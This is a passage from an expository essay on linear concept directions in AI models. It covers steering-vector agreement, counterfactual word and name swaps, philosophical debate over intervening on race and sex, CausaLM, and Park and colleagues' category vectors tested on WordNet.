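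For each behaviour, Braun used 250 questions to make pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer at the end, such as "A" or "B". For each pair, he subtracted one prompt's internal vector at layer 13 of the model's 32 layers from the other's, then averaged these differences to get a steering vector. He defined directional agreement as the average cosine between the difference vectors and the steering vector.

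He then steered the model on 500 other questions for each behaviour. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the difference vectors were much more scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector.

The method itself produces part of the correlation between agreement and the size of the effect. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and Braun did not rescale the steering vectors to a common length. Suppose the difference vectors for two behaviours all have length 10, but the agreement is 0.8 for one behaviour and 0.4 for the other. Their steering vectors have lengths 8 and 4, so the first shifts the model's activations twice as far. The difference vectors for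 the more steerable behaviours also tended to be longer before averaging.

The result about questions that steering pushed the wrong way is more convincing, because a shorter vector should mostly weaken an effect, not reverse it. It suggests that low agreement between pairs is a useful warning that a steering vector may be unreliable. But the study covers one model and one layer, and a correlation doesn't show that making the pairs agree more would make steering more reliable.

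The answer letters may also affect agreement. They would raise it if the behaviour always corresponded to "B", and lower it if the behaviour corresponded to "A" in half of the questions. High agreement can therefore come from badly balanced pairs or from a clear concept.

### Numbers in images

Researchers can use images to test whether a direction holds across very different examples. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied ten concepts in 46 vision models, which turn images into vectors. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres.

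An image usually has no exact counterpart, since a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, for example, also differ in slant and stroke width. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore matched 100 images of "two" with 100 images of "three" within each kind of image, minimizing the total distance between paired vectors. They left out one pair at a time and calculated the cosine between its difference vector and the average difference vector of the other pairs. To test transfer, they estimated the direction from one kind of image, such as digits, and compared it with difference vectors from another, such as fingers.

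The following table shows the results for three of the models. The supervised model learned from labelled images, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

| Model | Cosine within one kind of image | Cosine between kinds of image | Cases of transfer above the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.05 where detectable | 4 of 12 |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 12 of 12 |
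| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 12 of 12 |

Across all models and concepts, 99.1% of tests within one kind of image were above the baseline, compared with 52.2% of tests between kinds. Transfer varied by concept. It was detectable in 99.3% of tests for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, but only 18.3% for dry to wet.

The supervised model thus seems to have several directions for the change from two to three, one for each kind of image. Testing only digits would have shown strong agreement and missed the other directions. Similarly, with word pairs, a gender direction might fit family words such as brother/sister but fit professions badly, and an average over both would hide the difference.

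The results within one kind of image are less impressive than the 99.1% figure makes them look, because the baseline is random pairs of images. If the vectors for "two" and "three" only lie in different regions, the pairs will pass the test for the same reason that countries and capitals do. Matching the nearest images also removes some of the sideways variation, which makes the difference vectors more parallel. A shuffled baseline is harder to interpret here because there are no correct pairs to shuffle.

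Transfer between kinds of image is better evidence than agreement within one kind, because a feature such as the shape of a written 3 could create agreement among written digits but is unlikely to create it between written digits and images of fingers. Directions that transferred better also worked better as classifiers on other kinds of image. For all ten concepts, models with more agreement within each kind of image also tended to have more agreement between kinds.

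### How much a few pairs can show

For concepts with very few pairs, such as possessives with 4 and gender with 11, the way of measuring agreement has a large effect on the result. Fournier and colleagues show that if an average direction includes the pair being measured, the mean cosine with that direction is

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × OCS).

This gives 0.5 for 4 pairs even if the pairs have nothing in common, so that the OCS is 0. Leaving out the pair removes the problem but makes the estimated direction noisier, so real agreement looks weaker. The following table assumes that the difference vectors have equal length and that any two of them have the same cosine, either 0 or 0.3.

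| Number of pairs | Pair included, cosine 0 | Pair left out, cosine 0 | Pair included, cosine 0.3 | Pair left out, cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Results for concepts with different numbers of pairs are therefore not directly comparable. The average cosine between individual pairs doesn't have this problem, but it can still depend heavily on one unusual pair. Each pair is involved in half of the cosines when there are 4 pairs, 18% when there are 11, and about 3% when there are 63. A single pair such as king/queen, whose words can also refer to playing cards or, in the case of "queen", bees, could noticeably change the result for gender.

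Shuffling has little power with 4 pairs, since there are only 24 ways to match four first words with four second words. If the matching means nothing, the correct one still has a 1 in 24 chance of giving the highest agreement. In a test of 27 concepts with 4 pairs each, about one would be expected to reach this result by luck. With 11 pairs there are almost 40 million possible matchings, so shuffling could give strong evidence that the matching matters, though the exact degree of agreement would still be uncertain.

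Braun also measured how many pairs it takes to get a stable direction. He compared steering vectors from smaller samples with the vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs. Fewer may also be enough when the pairs are single words, because they contain less irrelevant text. But none of Park and colleagues' concepts has more than 63 pairs.

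### What a sound test would contain

A convincing test of a shared direction would combine several of these methods.

1. It would estimate the direction from some pairs and measure the agreement on others. Closely related pairs, such as man/woman and men/women, would stay on the same side of the split.
2. It would report cosines as well as projections or significance tests, because a very small cosine can be statistically significant.
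3. It would compare the correct pairs with shuffled pairs of the same words, and not only with random pairs from the vocabulary.
4. It would test transfer between groups, for example by estimating gender from family words and measuring it on professions.
5. It would use enough pairs to give a useful margin of error, and set the threshold for passing in advance.
6. It would limit its conclusion to the model, layer, concept and data that it tested.

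Lee and colleagues note that the same label can refer to different things. For example, Park and colleagues studied gender in word pairs such as king/queen, while other researchers studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a shared direction for the word pairs would not establish that there is one for gender bias in the sentences.

None of the experiments described here meets all six conditions. The shuffled comparison missing for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts would be easy to add, because it needs only the existing word lists and LLaMA-2's output vectors.

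## Whether gender and race can be changed while all else is held fixed

Even perfectly parallel difference vectors represent gender only if gender can be changed without changing anything else. This looks easy for words, since "he" can replace "she" in most sentences, but it is much less clear for people. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to ask how an employer would have treated someone if only that person's race or gender had been different. Counterfactual pairs rely on the same idea of changing one attribute and holding the rest fixed, so the disagreement also matters for concept directions.

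### The argument against "the same person, but of another race"

Courts and social scientists often define discrimination by a counterfactual. According to an article in Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a test from a court decision. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

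Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. One of her examples is a US National Research Council report that illustrates the model with a Dr. Seuss story about Sneetches, creatures some of which have a star stamped on them. Stamping a star on a Sneetch changes nothing else about it, and under the model, race can likewise be changed while everything else about a person stays the same.

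In the statistical version of the model, each unit u, such as a job applicant, has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) with the treatment and Y_c(u) without it. The causal effect on that unit is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each unit, so researchers compare groups that are alike in other respects. But both outcomes have to make sense for the same unit. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland argued that they don't when the supposed cause is an attribute such as race. A patient remains the same patient whether or not they take a drug, but changing an attribute turns the unit into a different one. Holland and Donald Rubin's slogan for this view was "no causation without manipulation".

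A related problem is that the effect of changing someone's race depends on when the change happens. In a 1984 comedy sketch, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White", and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The make-up changes how strangers see him, but it doesn't make him the man he would have been if he had grown up white. That man might have had a different education, accent and sense of humour, so we can't hold these fixed and change only the race.

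Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about what race is, not about the practical difficulty of changing it. She holds that racial categories developed through slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schools, and that they don't exist apart from the social meanings this history created. Freckles are also a visible feature of the skin, but they don't have this history, so there is no need for a law against freckle discrimination.

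*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to sex. It distinguishes between causing something and constituting it, which means being part of what makes it the thing it is. A rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. If we remove one hydrogen atom, we get a hydroxide ion, not water with one feature changed.

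Causal diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that we could in principle change each causal mechanism without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of religion to explain why this is a problem. If being Catholic and attending Sunday Mass were separate variables, we could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead and leave Catholicism otherwise unchanged. They argue that "Catholic" would then mean something different.

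Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but this gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl's diagram treats sex as a cause of the choice of department, so he can ask what would happen if sex changed and the department stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between mathematics and men is part of what sex means socially, so we can't hold it fixed as a separate effect.

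The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that race caused an outcome is to say that the outcome would have been different if the person's race had been different and everything else had been the same.
2. This claim has a definite meaning only if we can describe an intervention that changes race and directly changes nothing else.
3. Social position, history and treatment by others partly constitute a person's race.
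4. Changing a person's race therefore means changing some of these things too.
5. So no intervention changes only race, and the claim that race caused an outcome has no definite meaning.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that social categories often may not allow a suitable counterfactual intervention. This would be a problem for fairness tests that depend on what an algorithm would have decided if someone's race had been different.

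The third premise is the most controversial. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) distinguish two views of how society constructs race. On the "thin" view, race consists only of appearance and ancestry, though society determines their importance. Schooling and housing are then effects of race, and we could in principle hold them fixed while changing race. The argument depends on the "thick" view, on which social facts are part of a person's race.

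It is also unclear how far the argument applies to individual cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can reject the Pope's infallibility and still be Catholic. They claim that the category would change if all Catholics rejected it. But an employer makes decisions about individuals, and a question about one applicant may not require us to imagine a different society.

### What the replies deny

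Pearl denies that anyone has to be able to carry out the intervention. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, illustrates this with smoking. An ethics board would never let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would involve. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can change a person's race, but not to the objection that we can't say what the change would consist of. To answer the second objection, Pearl would also have to reject the thick view and treat schooling and housing as effects of race.

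In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race instead. The unit is now the employer, who would be the same whichever of two applications they read. The applicant's education can stay fixed because it was complete before the employer saw the application. On this approach, a claim about discrimination doesn't have to be about the applicant's own race, and the approach is compatible with any view of what race is.

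Kohler-Hausmann responds that the same problem arises in the employer's mind. If a Black applicant and a white applicant both have a high school diploma, the employer may interpret the diplomas differently, because segregation often leaves schools in Black and white neighbourhoods with different average quality. Applications that are identical on paper then differ in more than race to the employer. This undermines the claim that the experiment isolates race, but it doesn't make the experiment useless, since the employer has still responded differently to the same diploma. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such experiments can be evidence of discrimination, but she thinks this is because of our judgments about what treatment is fair, not because they isolate a cause.

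Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) accept that race is a social construct and compare it to a bundle of sticks. They argue that a researcher can't change the whole bundle but can usefully change single sticks, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that each stick may have its effects only as part of the bundle. Weinberger adds that the metaphor leaves unclear which changes are relevant. Replacing "Greg" with "Tom" changes the name as much as replacing it with "Jamal", but only the change to "Jamal" tests for racial discrimination.

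Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) accept that there is no reasonable intervention on race and instead reinterpret the statistics. Suppose a regression predicts health from race and socioeconomic status. They interpret the coefficient for race as the health gap that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as white people. The imagined intervention changes socioeconomic status, and it is easier to define than an intervention on race. They avoid the conclusion by giving up the claim that race itself is the cause. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the relationship between race and health would stay the same in a society that had changed so much. Her doubt seems most serious when the imagined change is large.

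Weinberger argues that we can test the effect of race without intervening on it. He describes three variables: a category (such as race), a signal (such as a name), and an outcome (such as an invitation to an interview). Outside the experiment, the signal reliably tracks the category. In the experiment, the researcher changes the signal to the value it would have for the other category. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the information that an applicant of the other race would have sent.

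For example, nobody can turn a forged painting into an original to find out whether authenticity raises the price. But a researcher could tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see how much less they offer. The importance of authenticity is a social fact, but a painting's authenticity doesn't depend on its label. Weinberger argues that race can likewise be socially constructed without being identical to its signals.

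Weinberger's account covers cases in which someone detects a person's race and responds to it. It is less suited to discrimination through proxies, such as when a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods. It may also imply that a white applicant does not experience racial discrimination when an employer mistakes him for Black and rejects him. Weinberger acknowledges that this implication is controversial.

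Mossé and colleagues question what should be held fixed. They use the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. We can't change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but it would be odd to conclude from this that red doesn't cause the pecking. "Red" and "crimson" describe the same feature at different levels of detail, so they shouldn't appear as separate variables in one causal diagram.

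Race could likewise be a high-level description of many detailed attributes. Changing race would then mean changing some of these attributes, and only things that are not part of race would have to stay fixed. On this view, social facts still partly constitute race, but an intervention on race does not have to hold them fixed.

This approach requires causal consistency. All the detailed changes that amount to the same change in race must have at least approximately the same effect on the outcome. The bird meets this requirement if it pecks at crimson and scarlet objects equally often. It is much less obvious that an employer would respond the same way to a name, an accent and a photograph that all indicate the same race.

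### What the résumé experiment changed

The best-known test case is an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, published in 2004. They sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that were stereotypically white, such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, or stereotypically Black, such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. They then counted the callbacks. Mossé and colleagues report that résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, and that a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names.

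Weinberger says that Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names using birth certificates, to see which were more common among Black or white people, and a survey of how people perceived them. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names that respondents did not recognise as such. An employer who doesn't associate a name with a race can't respond to that association, so including these names would have made the test less sensitive.

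Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the applicants' qualifications could explain the gap only by chance. The experiment is strong evidence that the names caused the gap, but it is harder to say what about the names mattered.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites several studies, including Gaddis (2017), that found that distinctively Black names also trigger beliefs about socioeconomic status. Other studies it cites found that such names affect beliefs about criminal records. An employer who prefers Emily to Lakisha may therefore be responding to race, to assumed class or to both.

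The following callback rates are invented, but they produce the same 50% difference. They are based on the assumption that some names suggest a higher social class than others.

| Names | Callbacks if the name suggests a higher class | Callbacks if the name suggests a lower class | Share of names that suggest a higher class | Overall callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 9% | 80% | 11.4% |
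| Black | 10% | 7% | 20% | 7.6% |

The overall gap in callback rates between white and Black names is 3.8 percentage points. Among names that suggest the same class, the gap is 2 points. VanderWeele and Robinson's approach also gives 2 points, because Black names with the same class distribution as white ones would get callbacks 9.4% of the time. The remaining 1.8 points come from differences in the class that the names suggest.

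Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that whether 2 points is the effect of race, with class as a confound, depends on what it means to perceive someone as Black. If assumptions about class are part of that perception, holding class fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. If they are separate from it, failing to control for class makes the effect look too large.

They add that researchers often settle the question with an unstated judgment about fairness. Suppose an employer rejects Lakisha because he assumes from her name that she is poor. Someone who considers this a form of racial discrimination will want the estimate of 3.8 points, while someone who considers it a separate wrong, or no wrong at all, will prefer the estimate of 2 points. Sending more résumés would make both estimates more precise, but researchers would still have to choose between them.

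The class associations also matter for Weinberger's account, since he counts a difference in callbacks as evidence of racial discrimination if the names differ in what they convey about race but not in what they convey about other features. Researchers can try to meet this condition by choosing names that suggest the same class. But those names may be unusual, so the result may not apply to most applicants.

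### Changing a word instead of a person

Text avoids some of these problems. We can change "She is a lawyer" to "He is a lawyer" without having to keep a real person the same or consider how their childhood would have differed. Both sentences are ordinary English. The edit changes the lawyer's stated gender, which is all we need to define a direction for the words "he" and "she".

It can be unclear what should stay fixed when a person's sex is changed in a counterfactual. Weinberger discusses a legal argument about a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. Comparing him with a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept, suggests discrimination by sex. Comparing him with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired, suggests discrimination by sexual orientation.

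The same choice arises in a sentence such as "He lives with his husband". We could change it to "She lives with her husband", which keeps the spouse's gender but turns a same-sex couple into an opposite-sex couple, or to "She lives with her wife", which keeps the couple same-sex but changes the spouse's gender. Both versions change something besides the first person's gender. A program that swaps every gendered word would produce the second version, and its programmer may not have noticed that there was a choice.

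Race is harder to change this way because English has few word pairs for it. English marks gender in some pronouns, titles ("Mr" and "Mrs"), words for relatives ("brother" and "sister") and names of occupations, but it has no pronouns, titles or words for relatives that indicate race. None of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts is about race.

In the most obvious word pair for race, "white" and "black", both words more often name colours, so their difference vector would include whatever distinguishes black from white in descriptions of clothes, coffee and chess pieces. One pair would be too few to average out such differences. Phrases such as "a white lawyer" and "a Black lawyer" make the racial meaning clear, but because they contain several words, researchers can use them only to compare contexts.

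Names are easier to find in large numbers, and a text with a different name still reads naturally. But names also differ in how common they are and in their associations with class, age, region and religion. If most of the Black names suggest a lower class than the white names paired with them, class may be a shared confound that averaging can't remove. Matching the names in each pair by class would help only if class is a confound. If class is part of what race means, matching would also remove part of the target.

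Park and colleagues require that the two contexts in a pair not differ in any concept separable from the target concept, which makes this disagreement precise. Suppose that replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" makes a model more likely to mention a poor neighbourhood later in the text, even among continuations about people of the same race. The pair fails the requirement if race and class are separable, but it may pass if class is part of race, because the two are then not separable and the requirement doesn't apply to class.

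Park and colleagues' own test would classify race and class as separable, because texts can describe rich and poor people of any race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of the Catholic who rejects the Pope's infallibility suggests why this might not be enough to show that one can be changed while the other is held fixed. All four combinations of being Catholic and accepting infallibility exist, but this doesn't show that Catholicism would mean the same if the two were no longer connected. Likewise, a writer may be able to express all four combinations in a four-word square without this showing that a concept would keep its meaning if the usual combinations changed.

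### Name swaps in tests of language models

A researcher can easily repeat the résumé experiment with a language model by giving it the same résumé with different names, asking it to recommend or reject the applicant, and comparing the answers. This follows Greiner and Rubin's proposal, with the model in place of the employer.

A researcher can test the effect of a name more directly on a model than on a human employer. An employer can read a résumé for the first time only once, so their response to the same résumé with the other name remains unknown. A model that doesn't keep a memory between conversations can process both versions from exactly the same starting point. The researcher can then observe both potential outcomes, either by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" or by using the same random numbers to generate both answers. This solves the problem of the missing outcome,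 but it doesn't establish what the name represents.

A single pair of names gives little evidence about the effect of race. Suppose a model rates a résumé at 70 out of 100 with the name Greg and 66 with Jamal. If it gives 65 with Tom, the difference between Greg and Jamal may have nothing to do with race. A useful test needs many names from each group and must compare the differences between groups with the differences within them.

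The model must also associate the names with race. Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey measured what people inferred from names, and a model may infer something else. Researchers could prompt the model for the likely race, class and age of a person with each name, though its answers may not reflect everything that affects its decisions. Finding no difference in its decisions across the names would be reassuring only if the model associated them with different races.

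The position of the name also matters. Most language models process text from left to right, so a name at the top of the résumé can affect the model's internal vectors for everything after it, including the applicant's school. The model may then interpret the same school differently, as in Kohler-Hausmann's example of the diploma. If the name comes last, the vectors for the school are identical in both versions, although the model can still combine the name with the school when it makes its recommendation. Comparing the two positions would give some indication of whether the name changes how the model interprets the rest of the résumé.

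Mossé and colleagues' requirement of causal consistency suggests a further test. The researcher could indicate the applicant's race by a name in one version, an explicit statement in another and membership of a student association in a third. If all three have a similar effect on the model's recommendation, it is reasonable to call this an effect of race, but if only the names have an effect, it is safer to call it an effect of names. Concept directions can be tested in the same way. If the model represents race as one direction, the difference vectors from changing names should be nearly parallel to those from changing explicit descriptions.

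A name swap can't measure everything people mean by racial bias in a model. If the model penalises applicants for living in a mostly Black neighbourhood, it may give the same rating to Greg and Jamal at the same address. The test would show no effect of the name, although the model would still disadvantage many Black applicants.

### Swapped texts in CausaLM

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) used swapped texts to check a method for measuring how much a concept affects a text classifier. They assume that one concept in a text can be changed while all the others stay the same. Critics reject this assumption for race and gender in people.

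Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates to make this assumption as realistic as possible. The classifier had to recognise the mood of each sentence, such as joy or fear. The gender counterfactual of "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" replaces "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he", and the race counterfactual only replaces "Sara" with "Nia". The program picked the new names at random from lists of male and female names common among African Americans or people of European descent. Feder and colleagues note that treating race and gender as binary is a simplification.

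They measured the effect of a swap as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the moods. For example, if a swap changes the probabilities of three moods from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They treated the average over all sentences as the true effect.

Swapped texts are not always available, so CausaLM changes the model instead of the text. It continues to train BERT, an older language model, on three tasks at once:

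1. BERT keeps practising its original tasks, such as predicting missing words.
2. It learns to make a control concept, such as race, easy to recognise from its internal vectors.
3. It learns to make the concept under study, such as gender, hard to recognise.

Feder and colleagues then trained one mood classifier on the original BERT and another on the version trained not to encode gender. The average difference between the two classifiers' predictions is CausaLM's estimate of the effect of gender.

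They repeated the test with different correlations between the concept and the mood, for example by making one gender more common in sentences about a particular mood. They also tried two other methods: comparing the average predictions for the two groups, and repeatedly removing probe directions, which Kumar and colleagues later criticised.

| Concept | Correlation with mood | Effect of swapping | CausaLM's estimate | Difference between group averages | Removing probe directions |
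|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are never more than 0.039 from the effect of swapping. Removing probe directions greatly overestimates the effect, possibly because it also removes information about other concepts. This fits the earlier evidence that probe directions often include more than the intended concept.

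Estimates of small effects are less certain. When race and mood are almost uncorrelated, CausaLM's estimate is more than three times the effect measured by swapping. Training a second classifier may change some predictions even if the concept has no effect, which would matter most when the true effect is close to zero.

The two quantities also measure different things. Suppose a classifier gives joy a probability of 0.6 for Sara and 0.4 for Nia, and fear is the only other mood. Swapping the names changes the probabilities of joy and fear by 0.2 each, for a total effect of 0.4. A model that has forgotten race might give joy a probability of 0.5 for both names. Forgetting then changes each probability by 0.1, for a total estimate of 0.2. The two numbers therefore need not be equal in general, though their close match in the table is useful evidence that the method works on these sentences.

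The effect of swapping adds up absolute changes, so if a name makes joy more likely in one sentence and less likely in another, the two changes don't cancel out. Replacing "Sara" with another name from the same list might therefore also produce an effect above zero, and without that baseline we can't tell how much of the 0.014 for race is due to race. With almost no correlation, the effect of gender is about six times that of race, but part of the difference could come from the gender swap changing pronouns as well as names.

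The swaps work because the templates contain little else that depends on the person. Feder and colleagues contrast them with a news commentary about Donald Trump. Replacing his name with another politician's would leave in place topics, events and opinions specific to Trump, and a reader could probably still tell whom the article was about. An author would have to rewrite much of the article to make it about someone else. Feder and colleagues had the same difficulty with the topics of product and movie reviews. Deleting the adjectives from a review usually leaves readable text, but there is no simple way to remove the topic and keep the rest, so they had no swapped reviews to check their topic estimates against.

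## Concepts that cannot be varied independently

Replacing "Sara" with "Dan" leaves most of a simple sentence intact, but no edit can turn a text about a dog into one about a mammal that isn't an animal. Some concepts are linked by their meanings, so better-matched word pairs wouldn't separate them. There are several kinds of link, and they affect difference vectors in different ways.

### How separability fails

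English to French and English to Russian are not separable because French and Russian are competing values of one variable. Each contrast can have its own direction, but the two difference vectors overlap because they start from the same English word. If the vectors for "king" and its French and Russian translations are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the difference vectors from "king" to the two translations have a cosine of 0.5. If context and output vectors also share the same axes, steering from English to French raises the log-odds of the Russian word against the English one by half as much as it raises those of the French word.

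Hierarchies cause a different problem because one cell of the four-word square is always empty. For example, nothing can be a mammal without being an animal. Suppose the first number in a vector represents being an animal and the second represents being a mammal, with "oak" at (0, 0), "trout" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (1, 1). The pairs trout/dog and oak/dog both go from a non-mammal to a mammal, but their difference vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), have a cosine of 0.71. In this example, the pairs give a single direction for being a mammal only if both words in each pair are animals.

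The meaning of a word such as "big" depends on what it describes. A big mouse is much smaller than a small house. This is compatible with the definition, which allows difference vectors to have different lengths. But a big mistake has worse consequences than a small one, and a big brother is older than a little one. The difference vectors for mice, mistakes and brothers may therefore point in different directions, even though "small mouse", "big mouse", "small mistake" and "big mistake" cover all four combinations of adjective and noun.

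"Fake" changes the meaning of the noun it modifies more drastically. A fake gun looks like a gun but usually can't fire. Fake fur doesn't come from an animal, but it may be as warm as real fur. A fake name can be an ordinary name that belongs to someone else. The steps from real to fake have something in common, but they remove different properties depending on the noun.

We can write the vector for such a combination as

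v(w, z) = m + a(w) + b(z) + i(w, z).

Here m is a constant, a(w) is the contribution of "real" or "fake", b(z) is the contribution of the noun, and i(w, z) is an interaction that depends on the particular combination. Changing real (0) to fake (1) for the same noun gives the difference vector

a(1) − a(0) + i(1, z) − i(0, z).

Subtraction cancels the noun's own contribution but leaves the interaction, so the difference vectors for guns, fur and names are parallel only if the interaction is zero or points the same way as the rest of the difference. Sex in deer and humans may have the same structure.

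Some concepts have no natural opposite. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which word pairs don't naturally cover. If the bridge were paired with the Brooklyn Bridge, the difference vector would also include the change from San Francisco to New York, and if it were paired with the Eiffel Tower, the vector would include the change to Paris. Comparing the bridge with many other things would make the result depend less on any one of them.

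### A vector for each category

Park and colleagues took a similar approach in 2024, when they extended their definition to concepts such as being an animal. They described a category by the set of tokens that belong to it, and called one category subordinate to another if all its tokens also belong to the other, as "mammal" is to "animal".

Under the new definition, adding the steering vector for "animal" to a context must make animal words more likely without affecting any concept that is separable from being an animal. It must also leave contrasts within the category, such as mammal against bird, unchanged. Otherwise, a vector that also made dogs more likely relative to eagles could count as the vector for "animal".

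This condition gives the vector a definite length, which a concept direction doesn't have:

1. Adding a vector ℓ to the context changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by the dot product of ℓ with the difference between their output vectors.
2. If ℓ represents "animal", this change must be zero, so "dog" and "eagle" have the same dot product with ℓ. The same is true of any two animal words, and of any two words that are not for animals.
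3. Adding a constant vector to every output vector doesn't affect the softmax, so we can choose the zero point that gives all non-animal words a dot product of 0.
4. The gap between animal words and other words then sets the length of the vector for "animal".

Fixing the lengths of category vectors makes adding and subtracting them meaningful. The direction from mammal to bird is the vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal".

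In the following invented example, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, 0, 1) for "bird". The last three columns give the change in each word's score when we add a vector to the context.

| Word | Output vector | Add "animal" | Add "mammal" | Add "bird" minus "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| eagle | (1, −1, 1) | +1 | 0 | +2 |
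| trout | (1, −1, −1) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus (0, 1, 0), which distinguishes mammals from other animals. Park and colleagues prove that this added vector must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Otherwise, making a text more about animals would also change the odds of mammals relative to other animals.

For categories that exclude each other, the theory predicts that the vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for "bird", "mammal" and "fish" were on a line instead, moving the context along the line towards "fish" would also change the odds of "mammal" against "bird". A model that can give the three categories any mix of probabilities therefore needs a triangle.

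### The WordNet experiments

Park and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per vector. They took the categories from WordNet and kept those with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They also whitened the output vectors, rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally across the vocabulary. Ordinary angles between whitened vectors match the angles given by the causal inner product.

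For each category, they used 70% of the words to find a direction along which the category's words have similar values and stand apart from other words. They then measured the remaining words on a scale where members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. For most categories, the average scores were close to these values. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the words in a category have something in common, and the method needs no counterfactual pairs.

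Another experiment added directions, such as the one from plant to animal, to the context and measured the change in log-odds for both the intended contrast and a contrast within one of the categories. The table gives the average change over all word pairs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Direction added | Change in the intended contrast | Contrast within a category | Change in that contrast |
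|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages agree well with the theory, but the effects on individual words fit it less closely. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that adding plant to animal typically raises or lowers the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile by a factor of about three. Park and colleagues also estimated these directions from all the words in each category, including the ones they tested.

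Finally, they tested whether a parent category's vector is perpendicular to the vector from parent to child. The cosine between the two was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, and results were similar for LLaMA-3-8B. The vectors were no longer perpendicular without whitening.

### Right angles in random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same code to five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories also had right angles and simplices, and so did animal categories in a model with random, untrained output vectors. Words for joy were centred on zero along the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Whitening accounts for the right angles, and a few random points in a space with 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex.

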